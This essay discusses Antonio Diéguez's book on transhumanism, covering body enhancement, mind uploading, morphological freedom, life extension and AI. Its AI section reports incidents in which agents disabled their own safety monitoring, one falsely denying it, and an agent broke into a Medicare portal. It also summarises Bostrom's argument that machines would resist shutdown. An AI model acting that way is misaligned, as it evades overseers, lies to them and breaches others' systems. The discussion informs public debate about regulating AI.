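# Antonio Diéguez's "Cuerpos inadecuados": the transhumanist challenge to philosophy

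## What is the book, and what does it add to the one Diéguez published in 2017?

*Cuerpos inadecuados: El desafío transhumanista a la filosofía* ("Inadequate Bodies: The Transhumanist Challenge to ...") is a book by the Spanish philosopher Antonio Diéguez about transhumanism, the movement that wants to change human beings substantially by applying technology directly to them. Herder published it in Barcelona in May 2021. Diéguez examines the promises and assumptions of transhumanists, and asks whether the usual objections to transhumanism hold. Herder published his earlier book on the movement, *Transhumanismo: la búsqueda tecnológica del mejoramiento humano* ("Transhumanism: The Technological Search for Human Enhancement"), in 2017.

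Diéguez is professor of logic and philosophy of science at the University of Málaga and worked on scientific realism and the philosophy of biology before he turned to transhumanism. He knows some of its leading figures personally. According to Echeverría (2021), who reviewed both books together, Diéguez spent a year at the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics in Oxford, then led by Julian Savulescu, a philosopher who defends genetic enhancement. The Future of Humanity Institute, led by Nick Bostrom, one of the best-known transhumanist philosophers, was one floor below, and Diéguez talked there with Bostrom's colleague Anders Sandberg.

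### The idea in the title

In the introduction, Diéguez describes transhumanism as a conviction. Quer (2022) summarises it in *Reseña de Cuerpos inadecuados* as the belief that human beings sit in an inadequate support, their body, and that technology can perfect it. The Spanish word for "support" is *soporte*, which also means the medium that holds a recording or a file, so the definition hints that the person is separate from the body.

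Transhumanists want to enhance this body, which means using drugs, genes or devices to raise a capacity beyond health rather than to treat disease. Diéguez sorts the proposals into physical, mental, emotional and moral enhancements. Quer remarks that the rest of the book makes little use of this classification, though it is a useful overview. In *La función ideológica del transhumanismo y algunos de sus presupuestos*, an article that became part of the book, Diéguez (2020) concludes that physical and emotional enhancement are viable, mostly through medicines. He considers improving moral conduct possible but full of technical and social problems, and raising intelligence by altering genes very implausible on present knowledge.

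Diéguez places transhumanism in the long history of people's attempts to improve themselves. Its means are new, since drugs, edited genes and implants act directly on the organism. Transhumanists differ on how far to go. Moderates want better human beings, while radicals want successors who are no longer human, which is what Diéguez means by posthumanism. He leaves aside the school of cultural theory that uses the same name, whose best-known representative is Rosi Braidotti. Bioconservatives oppose the technological alteration of human beings, usually in the name of human nature or dignity. The label comes from transhumanists, and Diéguez finds it a catch-all because it covers both the religious right and ecosocialists who regard transhumanism as an extreme form of capitalism.

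### The 2017 book and Ortega's philosophy of technique

The earlier book has five chapters. The first surveys the transhumanist movement. The second covers the route through computing, including superintelligent machines, cyborgs and the singularity, the predicted moment when self-improving machines far surpass human intelligence. The third covers the route through biology, using drugs and genetic engineering. The fifth, subtitled "cooling the promises", discusses the worth of an endless life and a research system that gives scientists who need funding good reason to promise too much.

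The fourth chapter, "Hay que saber qué desear" ("One must know what to desire"), makes the book more than a survey. It is about José Ortega y Gasset, the Spanish philosopher who published his *Meditación de la técnica* as newspaper articles in the 1930s. The chapter develops a reading of Ortega that Diéguez (2014) had set out three years before the book, in *La acción tecnológica desde la perspectiva orteguiana*.

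For Ortega, technique is the reform that humans impose on nature to satisfy their needs. Other animals, he thought, adapt to their surroundings, while humans adapt the surroundings to themselves and so create a second, artificial nature on top of the first. Diéguez corrects him here, since every living thing builds its own niche to some extent. The needs Ortega has in mind come mostly from the desire to live well, because instinct would have been enough for biological needs. What counts as living well depends on the life people have imagined for themselves, which Ortega illustrates with three human types. The English gentleman creates technique, the hidalgo (a Spanish petty nobleman) cuts his needs to the minimum instead, and the bodhisattva, who wants to dissolve his own individuality, develops techniques of body and mind.

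This leads to Ortega's most quoted thesis, that man has a history rather than a nature. In his view, each person has to make a life, as the "novelist of himself". Diéguez does not read Ortega as denying biology. Ortega also called the human being an "ontological centaur", half natural and half not, and Diéguez is willing to call the natural half "human nature" as long as nobody treats it as a set of fixed essential properties.

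People cannot learn from technique what to want, however. Ortega saw a "crisis of desires" in his own time. His example was a newly rich man who can buy anything, discovers that he wants nothing in particular, and gets a car, a pianola and a phonograph because other people want them. Diéguez applies the example to genes. If parents could choose their children's traits in what he calls a genetic supermarket, fashion and social pressure might determine their choices.

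Diéguez gives two reasons not to count Ortega as an ally of the transhumanists, even though Ortega called man an "infinitely plastic entity" and spoke of self-fabrication. The first, which he takes from the Ortega scholar José Lasaga, is that just before that famous sentence Ortega names the past as a limit to what humans can become. The memory of earlier ways of living, and of the suffering they caused, should guide people in judging what an authentic human life is. The second is that the purpose of technique was to fit the world to human beings. Remaking human beings into something else so that they fit a ruined Earth or another planet reverses that purpose. Diéguez adds that he cannot imagine the last Neanderthals celebrating their replacement by a superior species.

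Much enhancement passes this test. In the 2014 article, Diéguez accepts prostheses and implants that serve human well-being. He also accepts gene therapy, including heritable changes if they remove grave disease. Strengthening an existing human capacity, such as memory, requires case-by-case judgement. Adding a wholly new one, such as navigating in the dark by echolocation, would need a much fuller justification and wider agreement.

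I find the reply about purpose weaker than the practical advice that comes with it. It will persuade readers who already share Ortega's view of what technique is for, but a transhumanist can answer that purposes change. Diéguez himself grants that a technique aimed at posthumans would have to meet different criteria from those used so far. The appeal to the past has a similar gap. Lasaga counts biological nature as part of a past that man cannot change, and gene editing puts that in doubt. Diéguez also admits that Ortega never expressly considered the technical production of human beings.

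### What the 2021 book keeps and what it adds

The contents of *Cuerpos inadecuados* are as follows:

- Chapter 1, "Should we worry about transhumanism, the gene editing of humans and the rise of artificial intelligence?"
- Chapter 2, "Defeating death (the eternal dream)"
- Chapter 3, "The assumptions of transhumanism"
- Chapter 4, "Human nature once again"
- Chapter 5, "Human dignity: instructions for use"
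- Chapter 6, "The Galatea syndrome, or the fascination with techno-animals"
- Epilogue, "Transhumanism after the pandemic"

Ortega no longer has a chapter to himself, but Diéguez still draws on him. Diéguez ends the introduction by saying, in a passage that Echeverría quotes, that Ortega was among the first to put technique at the centre of philosophy and probably never imagined that it would really become "the theme of our time", the title of one of Ortega's own books. In chapter 1 Diéguez relies on him again for the claim that human beings have always been technical and have been constructing themselves from the start. Diéguez also repeats his doubts from 2017 about immortality and the singularity, with newer material.

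Most of the new material is in the second half. Diéguez had rejected a fixed human nature in the earlier book, and had since debated the matter with the Aristotelian philosopher Alfredo Marcos. Human nature and dignity now each have their own chapter. Quer considers the chapter on altered animals the most novel. In Chapter 3, Diéguez lists thirteen assumptions behind transhumanist writing and charges that transhumanism works as an ideology that makes certain technologies and business interests look legitimate. In the epilogue, he writes that Covid-19 exposed how badly people cope with uncertainty and vulnerability, and that Silicon Valley transhumanism has no adequate answer to humanity's problems.

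Diéguez seems to have changed his mind about a worry raised by the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In the 2014 article he shared the worry that merely knowing someone else had designed you could constrain you and prevent a full life. In chapter 5 of the 2021 book he counts Habermas among the thinkers who reject all heritable genetic changes based on extreme cases.

Echeverría explains that the book gathers articles Diéguez had recently published in specialised journals, but he finds a deep unity in it. Two of the articles are freely available. Chapter 2 corresponds to *¿Podremos vencer a la muerte?* (Diéguez, 2019), and both move from predictions about future society through research on ageing to the social problems of very long lives. The article appeared in *Transhumanismo* (2019), an issue of the magazine *Pasajes*. Diéguez coordinated the issue's dossier with Andrés Moya and interviewed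 Savulescu for the issue with Blanca Rodríguez. Chapter 3 corresponds to the 2020 article on ideology, and both discuss a polarised debate, then the ideological function, then the assumptions. Chapter 5 is probably based on an essay on appeals to dignity that Diéguez published in *Cuadernos Hispanoamericanos* in 2020.

Diéguez revised some of the article's claims for the book. In the article he thought it highly probable that working for the human and working for the posthuman would at some point exclude each other, while in the book, as Echeverría quotes it, he says that they will. He also expanded the last of the thirteen assumptions, which in the article concerned the moral value of accepting our limitations. The version that Moreno Sarmiento (2023) copies from the book in *Transhumanismo tecnocientífico, ¿un nuevo metarrelato?* adds uncertainties, vulnerabilities and fragilities, which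 suits a text completed during the pandemic.

### Between the enthusiasts and the prohibitionists

Diéguez complains that the debate is nearly always between people who condemn transhumanism outright and people who embrace it. He identifies with the "intermediate or moderately critical" positions, which he expects to be the most fruitful basis for legal regulation. He thinks part of the transhumanist movement has an interest in the polarisation, since few people outside the field will follow a dispute about nuances. He calls the choice a false dichotomy, because someone can want technology to relieve human misery without wanting an unregulated market, or condemn technology that serves only an elite and still recognise that some technology brings improvements.

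On law, Diéguez argues that if human beings are changing organisms, it is hard to see why their present state should be untouchable. But once a society accepts that some enhancement may be good, it has to settle who decides, by what criteria, and with what democratic legitimacy. Total prohibition and total permission both leave those questions unanswered, because neither policy requires an answer. Diéguez also doubts that either extreme could win enough support. A genetic market in which the parents' wishes alone decide has little backing among the public or scientists. Several expert bodies have also declined to treat germline editing, which changes genes in eggs, sperm or embryos so that descendants inherit the change, as forbidden in principle. In 2017 the US National Academies said they would permit clinical trials under strict regulation, for therapy only and where no reasonable alternative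 exists. In 2018 Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics did not rule out enhancement, provided that the change respects the welfare of the future person and social justice. The German Ethics Council unanimously rejected the idea that the germline is categorically inviolable.

This is decent evidence that regulators can work from a position between the two extremes. It does not show which position they should take, and the American and British reports already differ on enhancement. Diéguez acknowledges that where to set the limits still has to be worked out. In the article, he also assumes without argument that the two extremes are equally undesirable.

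Diéguez is open to particular enhancements, including heritable ones, but firmly opposes replacing humanity, so he is not halfway between the camps on every question. He maintains this combination of views in an interview with Catalán (2025), *Debemos estar abiertos a la posibilidad de mejoras humanas éticamente aceptables*. There he dismisses eternal life as science fiction but thinks an improved and longer human life is already possible. He says the challenge is to make it egalitarian and to regulate it so that it does not violate rights.

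### How reviewers received it

The reviews are favourable. Echeverría, writing in a journal devoted to Ortega, praises the conceptual precision of both books and recommends them for their commitment to a humanism inspired by Ortega. Diéguez himself was more cautious in 2014 about calling Ortega a humanist, because he thought Ortega was too suspicious of humanism's rationalist assumptions. Quer calls the book deep, balanced and broad, and a good way into the debate. He also observes that the criticism of transhumanism as a militant and commercial ideology stays secondary for most of the book, although that criticism may have the most important practical and political consequences. Torralba reviewed the book for the *Ramon Llull Journal of Applied Ethics* in *Diéguez, Antonio (2021). Cuerpos inadecuados*.

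Reviewers disagree somewhat about what kind of book it is. Moreno Sarmiento reads it as a continuation of the 2017 volume with a purpose "more propositional than expository", meaning that Diéguez puts forward his own views. Rosas Necoechea and Sánchez Muñoz (2026), in *Reseña “Cuerpos inadecuados”*, see no attempt at a revolution and call the book a "meeting point" for the facts of the debate, from which readers can form a responsible opinion. The publisher's description, on Perlego's e-book page *Cuerpos inadecuados*, is closer to this second view because it presents the book as covering the strengths, weaknesses and implications of the transhumanist arguments. But Moreno Sarmiento's reading fits the later chapters better. There Diéguez argues that neither human nature nor dignity can support a general ban on altering people, and he coins a name for a syndrome concerning the animals that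 biotechnology may produce.

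## Why would anyone think the human body inadequate, and what does Diéguez object to?

Thinking of the body as an inadequate container requires philosophical assumptions that wanting a healthier body does not. Chapter 3 contains thirteen assumptions, which Diéguez explains in his 2020 article on ideology. Five of them build on one another and end with people discarding their bodies.

### From blurred boundaries to a disposable body

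The reasoning starts from the claim that no sharp line separates the natural from the artificial. Artefacts differ from natural things only in that humans make them, directly or through machines. Having a function does not set artefacts apart, because hearts and kidneys have functions too, although no mind planned them.

Transhumanists also deny a sharp line between living and non-living things. Many of them regard organisms as biological machines that happen to run on carbon chemistry. Diéguez adds that this view is closer to Kant's, in which complex organisation marks life, and need not be Descartes's picture of living things as mere mechanisms. If consciousness emerges from complex biochemistry, something equally complex but made of other materials might be conscious too. A robot as intelligent as a human would then deserve moral consideration and rights, and a machine that held a formerly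 human mind would have an even better claim to them.

The next step is to describe life and mind as information. Diéguez's examples are the geneticist Craig Venter, who regards life as digital information coded in the genome, and the engineer Ray Kurzweil, who thinks that a human mind can be copied into a computer. If a mind is information, the material that carries it seems not to matter. Many transhumanists infer that the value of a human being does not depend on the material either. On this view, called substrate independence, the biological body is an accident of history. Losing it would not reduce human worth, and stronger, more durable materials might increase it. These transhumanists therefore want to improve the body with biotechnology for now and get rid of it once something better is available.

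Each step needs more support than the previous one gives it. Consciousness might be possible in silicon even if no one could copy it from one medium to another, and a body might be replaceable without being bad. Within the list, Diéguez raises no objection until the claim about value, which he says separates the mind from the biological body and so clashes with much of contemporary science and philosophy.

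The other eight assumptions concern what people may change and what they can expect from changing it. Transhumanists deny that any human nature deserves to be preserved at all costs, and they claim morphological freedom, the right to have the body one wants. They treat technological transformation as good in itself and as unstoppable, whatever laws people pass, yet they also expect to control its safety completely. These two expectations are in tension, because making a technology safe usually requires the power to hold it back. Transhumanists also assume that improved individuals will make a better society, as if an invisible hand (or a strong government) would harmonise everybody's choices. Finally, they judge a life by its enjoyment and give little weight to effort or to accepting limits.

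Diéguez warns that a transhumanist need not accept the whole list. He doesn't call the assumptions wholly false, and he thinks most of them need more discussion. The exception is technological determinism, the idea that whatever is feasible will happen, which he believes critics have already undermined enough. These warnings matter because Venter and Kurzweil are the only proponents he links to a particular assumption, and some prominent transhumanists reject items on the list. Max More, whose 1990 essay gave the modern movement its name, calls progress possible and desirable but not inevitable in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* (2013), and accepts that the same technologies could do serious harm. The list is useful to someone about to read transhumanist books, as Diéguez intended, but it is poor evidence of what any one transhumanist thinks.

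### Is this a new Gnosticism?

Diéguez writes that transhumanism treats the biological body as *despreciable* (contemptible) because it is weak, falls ill and dies. He calls this a secular version of an old Gnostic idea. The Gnostics were religious groups of the first centuries AD, many of whom taught that the spirit is imprisoned in a material body and that a special knowledge can free it. Transhumanism similarly holds that technology can let people leave the body behind, rise towards perfection and still be themselves. Quer finds the same charge in the book.

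More says it is a common misconception that transhumanists loathe their bodies. He thinks critics wrongly infer hatred from dissatisfaction. In his view the body is a "marvelous yet flawed piece of engineering", as one would expect of something that evolved without a designer. He says transhumanists typically want to choose the form of their bodies and to be able to live in different ones, including virtual ones.

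More is right about the attitude, since someone can want a better heart without hating hearts. The metaphysics also differs, because a Gnostic spirit can exist without matter, while More holds that a mind always needs some physical form. But his reply answers only part of the charge. *Despreciable* can mean "contemptible", but it can also describe a quantity as "negligible", and Diéguez goes on to say that in this view the body "is not important". A person who hopes to move from one body to another does treat each as dispensable, however much he admires it. In this weaker sense, the charge fits people who want to leave biology behind, but not those who want to slow ageing and keep the same body for longer, since they care a great deal about the biological body.

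### Could a person move into a computer?

Whether the body is dispensable depends on whether mind uploading, the proposed transfer of a person's mind to a computer, is possible. Diéguez suspects that Kurzweil and Bostrom favour uploading because biotechnology may come too late to save them. According to Quer, Diéguez considers uploading even less realistic than an endless biological life.

The proposal relies on an analogy with software: because the same program can run on different machines, a mind should be able to run on something other than a brain. In his 2019 article on death, Diéguez replies that this picture of the mind is far from evident. Defenders of the embodied mind hold that thinking depends on the brain, the rest of the living body, and the body's interactions with the world. If they are right, changing the body necessarily changes the mind, perhaps so much that the earlier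 individual no longer exists.

Diéguez also objects that nothing would guarantee an upload was still him, even if engineers could copy his mind or move it into a mechanical body. He mentions the view that uploading is a way of dying. Moreno Sarmiento similarly worries that the machine would receive only a set of data that hardly amounts to any of us.

Diéguez illustrates this with the film *RoboCop*, in which a company turns the murdered policeman Alex Murphy into a cyborg that has little to do with the man. The example is weaker than it looks because, as Diéguez admits, the company also erases Murphy's memory, so nobody can tell whether the new body or the lost memory accounts for the change. Some of the memories return later in the film, and viewers who feel that Murphy is coming back are giving more weight to memory than to the body. The film also doesn't show uploading, since the company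 builds the cyborg around what remains of Murphy.

Suppose a clinic scans Ana's brain without harming her and then starts two computers, each running a perfect copy of her mind. Both copies remember her childhood and believe that they are Ana. They cannot both be right, because they would then be one and the same person, yet someone could switch one off while the other kept running. Neither copy has the better claim. Ana herself is still in the clinic, and she would hardly agree to die because the copies were running well. Now suppose the scan destroys her brain and the clinic starts only one copy. That copy is related to Ana's earlier life exactly as the first two were. If they were not Ana, it is hard to see how her death could make this one Ana.

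Transhumanists have a reply to the objection about embodiment. According to More, most of them are functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. Pain, for example, is the state that injury produces and that makes a person want it to stop. Anything that plays the same role is the same state, whatever it is made of. More complains that critics confuse this view with dualism, although functionalists insist that something physical must play the role at every moment. Diéguez attributes to believers in uploading the view that a mind is a set of suitably linked inputs and outputs. More's account also includes the relations between mental states, which could differ in two systems with the same inputs and outputs.

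A functionalist can therefore accept much of what the defenders of embodiment say. If hormones, muscles and the gut contribute to thinking, engineers will have to reproduce their contribution too, in a robot or in a simulated body. That makes uploading much harder, but would make it impossible only if a mind needed living tissue itself, and not just what the tissue does. Diéguez does not argue for that stronger claim.

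Functionalism is less helpful on personal identity. In More's thought experiment, synthetic parts gradually replace someone's neurons while supporting the same level of thought, and he says that the same mind and personality "might persist". If surgeons did this to Ana, there would be no moment with two Anas, and it would be hard to identify a neuron whose removal killed her. But gradual replacement differs from scanning and copying, so its success would not show that a copy is Ana. And if someone kept the old neurons and reassembled them, there would again be two candidates for being Ana.

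The British philosopher Derek Parfit offers another way out in *Reasons and Persons*, which More cites. Parfit argued that what matters in survival is that somebody carries on one's memories, intentions and character, whether or not that person is identical to oneself. Ana could then care about her copies much as she cares about her own future, even if neither copy is her. This is a serious position, but people usually take "uploading" to promise that they themselves will wake up in the machine, and Parfit's view gives up that promise.

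Diéguez's objections therefore leave open the possibility of conscious machines, and even of a copy whose mind is as valuable as Ana's. But they show that someone can accept both possibilities and still believe that Ana dies in the scanner. Substrate independence concerns which materials can support a mind, not whether the mind in the computer will be Ana's.

### Morphological freedom

People who want to alter the body without leaving it do not need these theories of mind. They usually argue from rights. *Morphological Freedom* (Sandberg, 2013), which began as a talk in 2001, derives the right to change one's body from rights that many people already accept. People have a right to live and to seek happiness. Because they disagree about what happiness is, they need the freedom to act on their own ideas of it. That freedom is worth little if others control their bodies, so they also have a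 right to their own bodies. Together, these rights allow people to change their bodies, whether by dyeing their hair, having surgery or changing sex. Sandberg extends the argument to the brain, since freedom of thought implies freedom of brain activity. He adds that no line divides body from mind, a view nearly opposite to Gnosticism.

The right is negative, so if Sandberg wants green skin, nobody may stop him, but nobody has to help him. Nobody may force a change on him either, and he considers this possibly the most compelling reason to recognise the right. He imagines a health official who wants to save money by curing disabled people, including those who have made their disability part of who they are. He thinks a ban on compulsory treatment would not be enough, because the official could still denounce those who declined as irresponsible. Some critics think a right to be left alone is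 too weak. One of them, whom Sandberg discusses in a later chapter, argues that real consent also requires things like trustworthy information, a guaranteed income and universal healthcare.

Diéguez discusses morphological freedom in terms of genetics, and objects that its defenders usually exaggerate how far genes determine traits. They give too little weight to the environment and to epigenetic factors, which change gene activity without changing the DNA sequence. They also neglect that one gene can affect several traits, so an edit made for one purpose can change something else, and that a gene's effect can depend on other genes.

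Diéguez doubts, for example, that anyone will soon raise intelligence by altering genes. In genome-wide association studies, researchers compare the genomes of many people to find variants that tend to occur with a trait. These studies indicate that thousands of genes may contribute to intelligence, all of them interacting with the environment. Anyone trying to raise it substantially would probably have to edit many genes at once, with little idea of what else would change.

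This is a good argument against the promise that people will get the traits they choose, but it does not refute their right to try. Sandberg's derivation of that right has no premise about genes, and rights rarely come with a guarantee of success. People have a right to marry, for example, even though some marriages are unhappy. In *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*, Sandberg agrees that the results are uncertain. He describes the body as a complex adaptive system and expects that people will sometimes get results they did not intend. He sees this as a reason to allow experiments, because nobody can learn the effects in any other way, and suggests that those who experiment may owe other people a record of what happened.

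Uncertainty does narrow the right, however. Sandberg holds that people have a moral right to do something only if they are able to do it, so morphological freedom grows as technology develops. By that standard, nobody yet has a right to raise their intelligence by gene editing. He also accepts that a change may be too dangerous to count as an autonomous choice or to serve the person's interests.

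None of this gives parents a right over a child's genes. Sandberg restricts his essay to informed, consenting adults and sets aside what he calls "pre-persons". A right over one's own body cannot cover an embryo, because the embryo's body is not one's own. In *En defensa de la dignidad posthumana*, Bostrom (2005) distinguishes morphological freedom, the freedom to apply technologies to oneself, from reproductive freedom, which lets parents decide which reproductive technologies to use. He thinks a liberal democracy should normally restrict either freedom only when someone abuses it to harm another person.

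Diéguez treats morphological freedom as a principle of genetic enhancement, which conflates the two. But his point about genes is strongest for children. An adult who misjudges a change to his own body bears most of the consequences. With germline editing, the child bears them, and the child's descendants may too, though none of them had a say.

### Accepting limits

The last assumption on the list is harder to assess. Diéguez says transhumanists see human limitations only as barriers and suffering, and so find no moral education in accepting them. He describes a similar attitude to effort. If results and enjoyment are what count, reaching a goal with a device may be as valuable as reaching it by hard work, and much more pleasant. This would undermine the ideal of demanding a lot of oneself, on which part of traditional ethics relies.

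Diéguez does not explain in the article what people learn by accepting their limits. He cannot mean that they should accept every limit, since he favours treating disease and is open to some enhancements. Someone may learn patience from an illness and still have good reason to take the cure. Bostrom replies to those who revere the gifts of nature that these gifts include cancer, malaria and dementia, which people are wise to refuse.

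A weaker version of the point still holds. More himself does not expect a transhumanist future to be free of dangers, conflicts and struggle, and people who never aged could still die in accidents. They would still need to know how to live with what they cannot change, and a movement that treats every limit as a fault to repair is unlikely to teach them that.

Diéguez was completing the book when the pandemic raised this question. According to Quer, he describes in the epilogue how feeling vulnerable could frighten people into speeding up the modification of human beings in search of security. Transhumanists, he says, call this turning point the Great Transformation. In *El doble efecto de la pandemia en el discurso transhumanista* (2022), García-Barranquero and Diéguez write that Covid-19 exposed a vulnerability people had partly forgotten and made them more aware that their lives are finite.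 Transhumanists seized the opportunity to proclaim, more loudly than ever, the benefits of applying new technologies to human beings.

The pandemic cannot settle this dispute, because both sides already knew that bodies are vulnerable. But it counts against the idea that people must either resign themselves to a weak body or replace it. Vaccines, which Sandberg lists among familiar bodily modifications, made the disease much less dangerous while leaving people's bodies entirely human.

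## What does he make of the promises of endless life and superintelligent machines?

Diéguez takes research on ageing much more seriously than the promise of immortality. In his 2019 article on death, he thinks it very possible that people will live longer, and he doesn't rule out that biotechnology may one day extend life radically. But he finds no solid scientific basis for the hope of staying young indefinitely. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, a well-known transhumanist, nevertheless tells interviewers that the first person who will live a thousand years has already been born. Such hopes are old. Some of the people who preserved Lenin's body expected science to bring him back to life.

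### What the research on ageing supports

Diéguez leaves radical life extension open for biological reasons. Hydras show no signs of ageing, Greenland sharks can live four hundred years and bowhead whales more than two hundred, and researchers can try to find out how these animals slow or repair the damage of ageing. Most theories also trace ageing to contingent mechanisms. Carlos López Otín, María Blasco and colleagues listed nine main causes in 2013, among them unstable DNA, exhausted stem cells and old cells that no longer divide. If ageing has such causes, people may learn to control them.

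The most striking results he cites come from mice. Blasco studies telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes, which shorten each time a cell divides until it can no longer divide. Without altering any genes, her team added stem cells with unusually long telomeres to embryos, then bred mice from those embryos. According to Quer, the book credits the team's work on telomeres with extending the lives of mice by 13 per cent. The 2019 article gives larger figures for mice with progeria, a disease that causes premature ageing. Juan Carlos Izpisúa's team changed the activity of four genes, and the mice lived 30 per cent longer. López Otín's team used the gene-editing tool CRISPR and extended the mice's lives by just over 26 per cent.

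The smaller figure matters more for healthy people. Mice with progeria die early because they are ill, so a treatment that restores some of their lost lifespan may do nothing for a healthy mouse. A 13 per cent gain would add about ten years to a human life of eighty, if the effect carried over to people at all.

Diéguez also cites a forecast in *The Lancet* that life expectancy would rise by 4.4 years by 2040, or by seven to eight years in the best scenario. Forecasters reach such numbers by projecting trends in disease and mortality, so the forecast is a good guide to what will happen without a breakthrough, but it cannot rule one out.

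Trials in people have achieved much less. Senolytic drugs are meant to clear away damaged cells that cause inflammation as they build up. In 2018 the company Unity Biotechnology began testing one on forty patients with osteoarthritis, and other researchers published promising results from a pilot study of patients with a lung disease. In 2020 Unity announced that its drug had relieved knee pain no better than a placebo in a larger trial. When Catalán interviewed him at the end of 2025, Diéguez called the results in humans modest so far. By then, no trial had shown that a treatment makes people live longer by slowing their ageing.

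In the same interview he said that many scientists accept that people might live to 150 or more, a more generous view than in 2019, when he was sceptical about doubling the human lifespan. But he had become firmer about immortality. In 2019 he wrote that the research gave no grounds for expecting it, and in 2025 he said he did not believe it was possible. Unless he means immortality literally, the earlier statement fits the evidence better, because researchers have not established that the obstacles he lists exist, such as a fixed limit to lifespan or errors in DNA repair that nobody can eliminate.

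### Would very long lives be good?

Some critics would object to endless life even if the science worked. They argue that people value their lives because they know their lives will end, and that someone with unlimited time could put off every decision and would tire of every pleasure. The Italian philosopher Davide Sisto calls death a "sculptor" because only death settles which of the lives a person could have lived was theirs. On his view, someone who lived long enough to try them all would have no distinct identity.

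Diéguez is not at all sure that these critics are right, and he does not build on their argument. He told Catalán that he sees little practical point in the dispute, because he doesn't expect immortality. The argument also has a gap, since people who did not age could still die in an accident tomorrow and so could never count on having time for everything. Still, Diéguez ends the 2019 article by imagining a posthuman who must ask again and again why it makes sense to go on living.

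His own objections are mostly about society. He sees the search for immortality as a flight from present problems, and says the culture industry gives more attention to escaping biology as climate change and ruined ecosystems put humanity in greater danger. He adds that criticism should not centre on this. That is sensible, because a country can fund research on ageing and still cut its emissions.

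The objection about inequality is harder to answer. While treatments stay expensive, only the rich will have them, and Diéguez expects a caste that differs from everyone else biologically as well as economically. Transhumanists reply that prices will fall, as they did for mobile phones. He accepts that this could happen, but says an elite would already have its advantage by then. How long the advantage lasted would depend on the treatment. If rich people took a drug ten years before everyone else, the gap could close once the drug became cheap, but if they edited their children's genes, their descendants might inherit the advantage and use it to stay ahead.

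Other problems would arise only if people lived for centuries. Without migration, a population stays the same size only if births equal deaths each year, and yearly deaths are roughly the population divided by the average lifespan. A country of 80 million people who live for 80 years can therefore have a million births a year without growing, but only 100,000 if they live for 800 years. Diéguez concludes that governments would have to limit births very strictly, and that one generation would occupy the planet almost permanently.

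He also warns that no welfare system is ready for such lives, since rich countries already struggle to pay for pensions and retired people's health care. But the cost depends on how long people are retired and ill, not just on how long they live. Diéguez himself expects that people would have to work much longer, and would change professions because no job could satisfy anyone for hundreds of years. He thinks that after so long, their children would be like strangers to them. He also expects many talented people to be frustrated, because a society has room for only so many famous writers and great athletes.

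He describes this future as a society of young people with the minds of pensioners, who have a lot of experience but take fewer risks and perhaps create less. This is his most speculative objection. Older people may be cautious partly because their brains have aged or they have little time left to recover from a mistake, and a treatment that kept the whole body young would change both.

Diéguez thinks it is more useful to discuss a few extra decades of life than immortality. He told Catalán that a moderate extension of healthy life seems desirable because it would help people complete a meaningful life project. Whether it made them happier would depend on what they did with the time. A moderate extension would still create problems with access and pensions, but nobody would need to ration births, as he fears they would if people lived forever.

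### Intelligence, consciousness and the wish to dominate

More of what Diéguez writes about artificial intelligence is now out of date. In a passage from chapter 1 that Echeverría quotes, Diéguez says that existing machines show great intelligence only in very specific tasks and that none is even remotely self-conscious. He considers a superintelligence that wants to rule the world pure fiction for now, and thinks it may well remain so indefinitely.

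According to Echeverría, the book argues that robots lack human adaptability because people design them for particular tasks and they cannot invent new ones. The claim about particular tasks was reasonable in 2021 but is now out of date. It describes an industrial robot well, but nobody builds a general-purpose model for one particular task. A single such model can translate, write software and prove mathematical theorems. As an agent, it can also carry out a long task by using other programs.

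In *El apocalipsis*, written in February 2026, Diéguez (2026) still asks whether general AI is feasible. He means an AI that can understand the world at least as well as a human being, which is a different standard from doing many kinds of task. Understanding is difficult to test, and someone could keep doubting that a machine had it whatever the machine did. The doubt may be justified, but it is little help in judging how much such a machine could accomplish or how much damage it could do.

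His claim about consciousness has held up better, although his reason for it supports a weaker conclusion. He says that nobody knows what consciousness is, let alone how to create it. If so, nobody has good grounds for announcing that a machine is conscious. But this ignorance doesn't rule out a conscious machine either, because people can produce a thing without understanding it, as parents do when they have conscious children.

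The fear of superintelligence does not depend on machines being conscious or wanting power for its own sake. Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread this fear, argued that a machine with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and prevent people from switching it off, since both would help it reach the goal.

Recent incidents with AI agents show how harm can occur without such a wish. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reports two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the agents might simply have been too persistent, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. In June, another OpenAI agent had broken into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.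 *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

These incidents did not come close to threatening human survival, so they do not refute Diéguez's doubts about an existential danger. They do undermine his reason for reassurance, because a machine can get past the limits people set for it without wanting to rule anyone. In his 2026 essay, Diéguez reports a related point from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and the writer Michael Bhaskar. They argue that an AI could cause a global disaster without being superintelligent, if it were powerful enough to help someone make a lethal biological weapon, or to set off a nuclear attack.

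Quer finds Diéguez even more sceptical about the singularity than about general AI, although he calls its political and social consequences terrifying. Kurzweil predicts that machines will improve themselves at an exponential rate and then take control of everything. AI systems now do part of the research behind their successors, so self-improvement is less fanciful than it was in 2021. It doesn't follow that the improvement will keep accelerating, or that people will lose control.

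### Who should control the technology?

Diéguez wants readers to worry less about a future superintelligence and more about companies that already have great power. Quer reports that in chapter 1 Diéguez describes the large technology companies as oligopolies that operate without control. He wants the ethics of digital technology to carry as much weight in public debate as bioethics does, though he admits that the influence of bioethics is limited too. Echeverría notes that Diéguez supports this with European Union documents, including the Commission's 2020 white paper on AI.

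He was more specific later, in the 2025 interview with Catalán, where he praised the European Union's AI law as a model and asked why AI should be an exception when aviation, cars and medicines all have strict rules. He called AI very beneficial, particularly in health care, but warned against leaving decisions about everyone's future to executives such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk. He also mentioned harms people already suffer, such as companies invading their privacy or training models on authors' work without permission.

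This part of his case has held up best. The Australian government, for instance, learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the Medicare portal in June. A duty to report such breaches promptly would address that problem. But in the 2026 essay Diéguez goes further, saying that containing Silicon Valley is more urgent, and easier, than containing AI. The two tasks overlap more than this suggests. To restrain an AI company, a government has to decide what the company's systems may do, how well the company must test them and when it must switch them off, so the government has to know how dangerous the systems are. Restraining Californian companies would also do little about developers in China.

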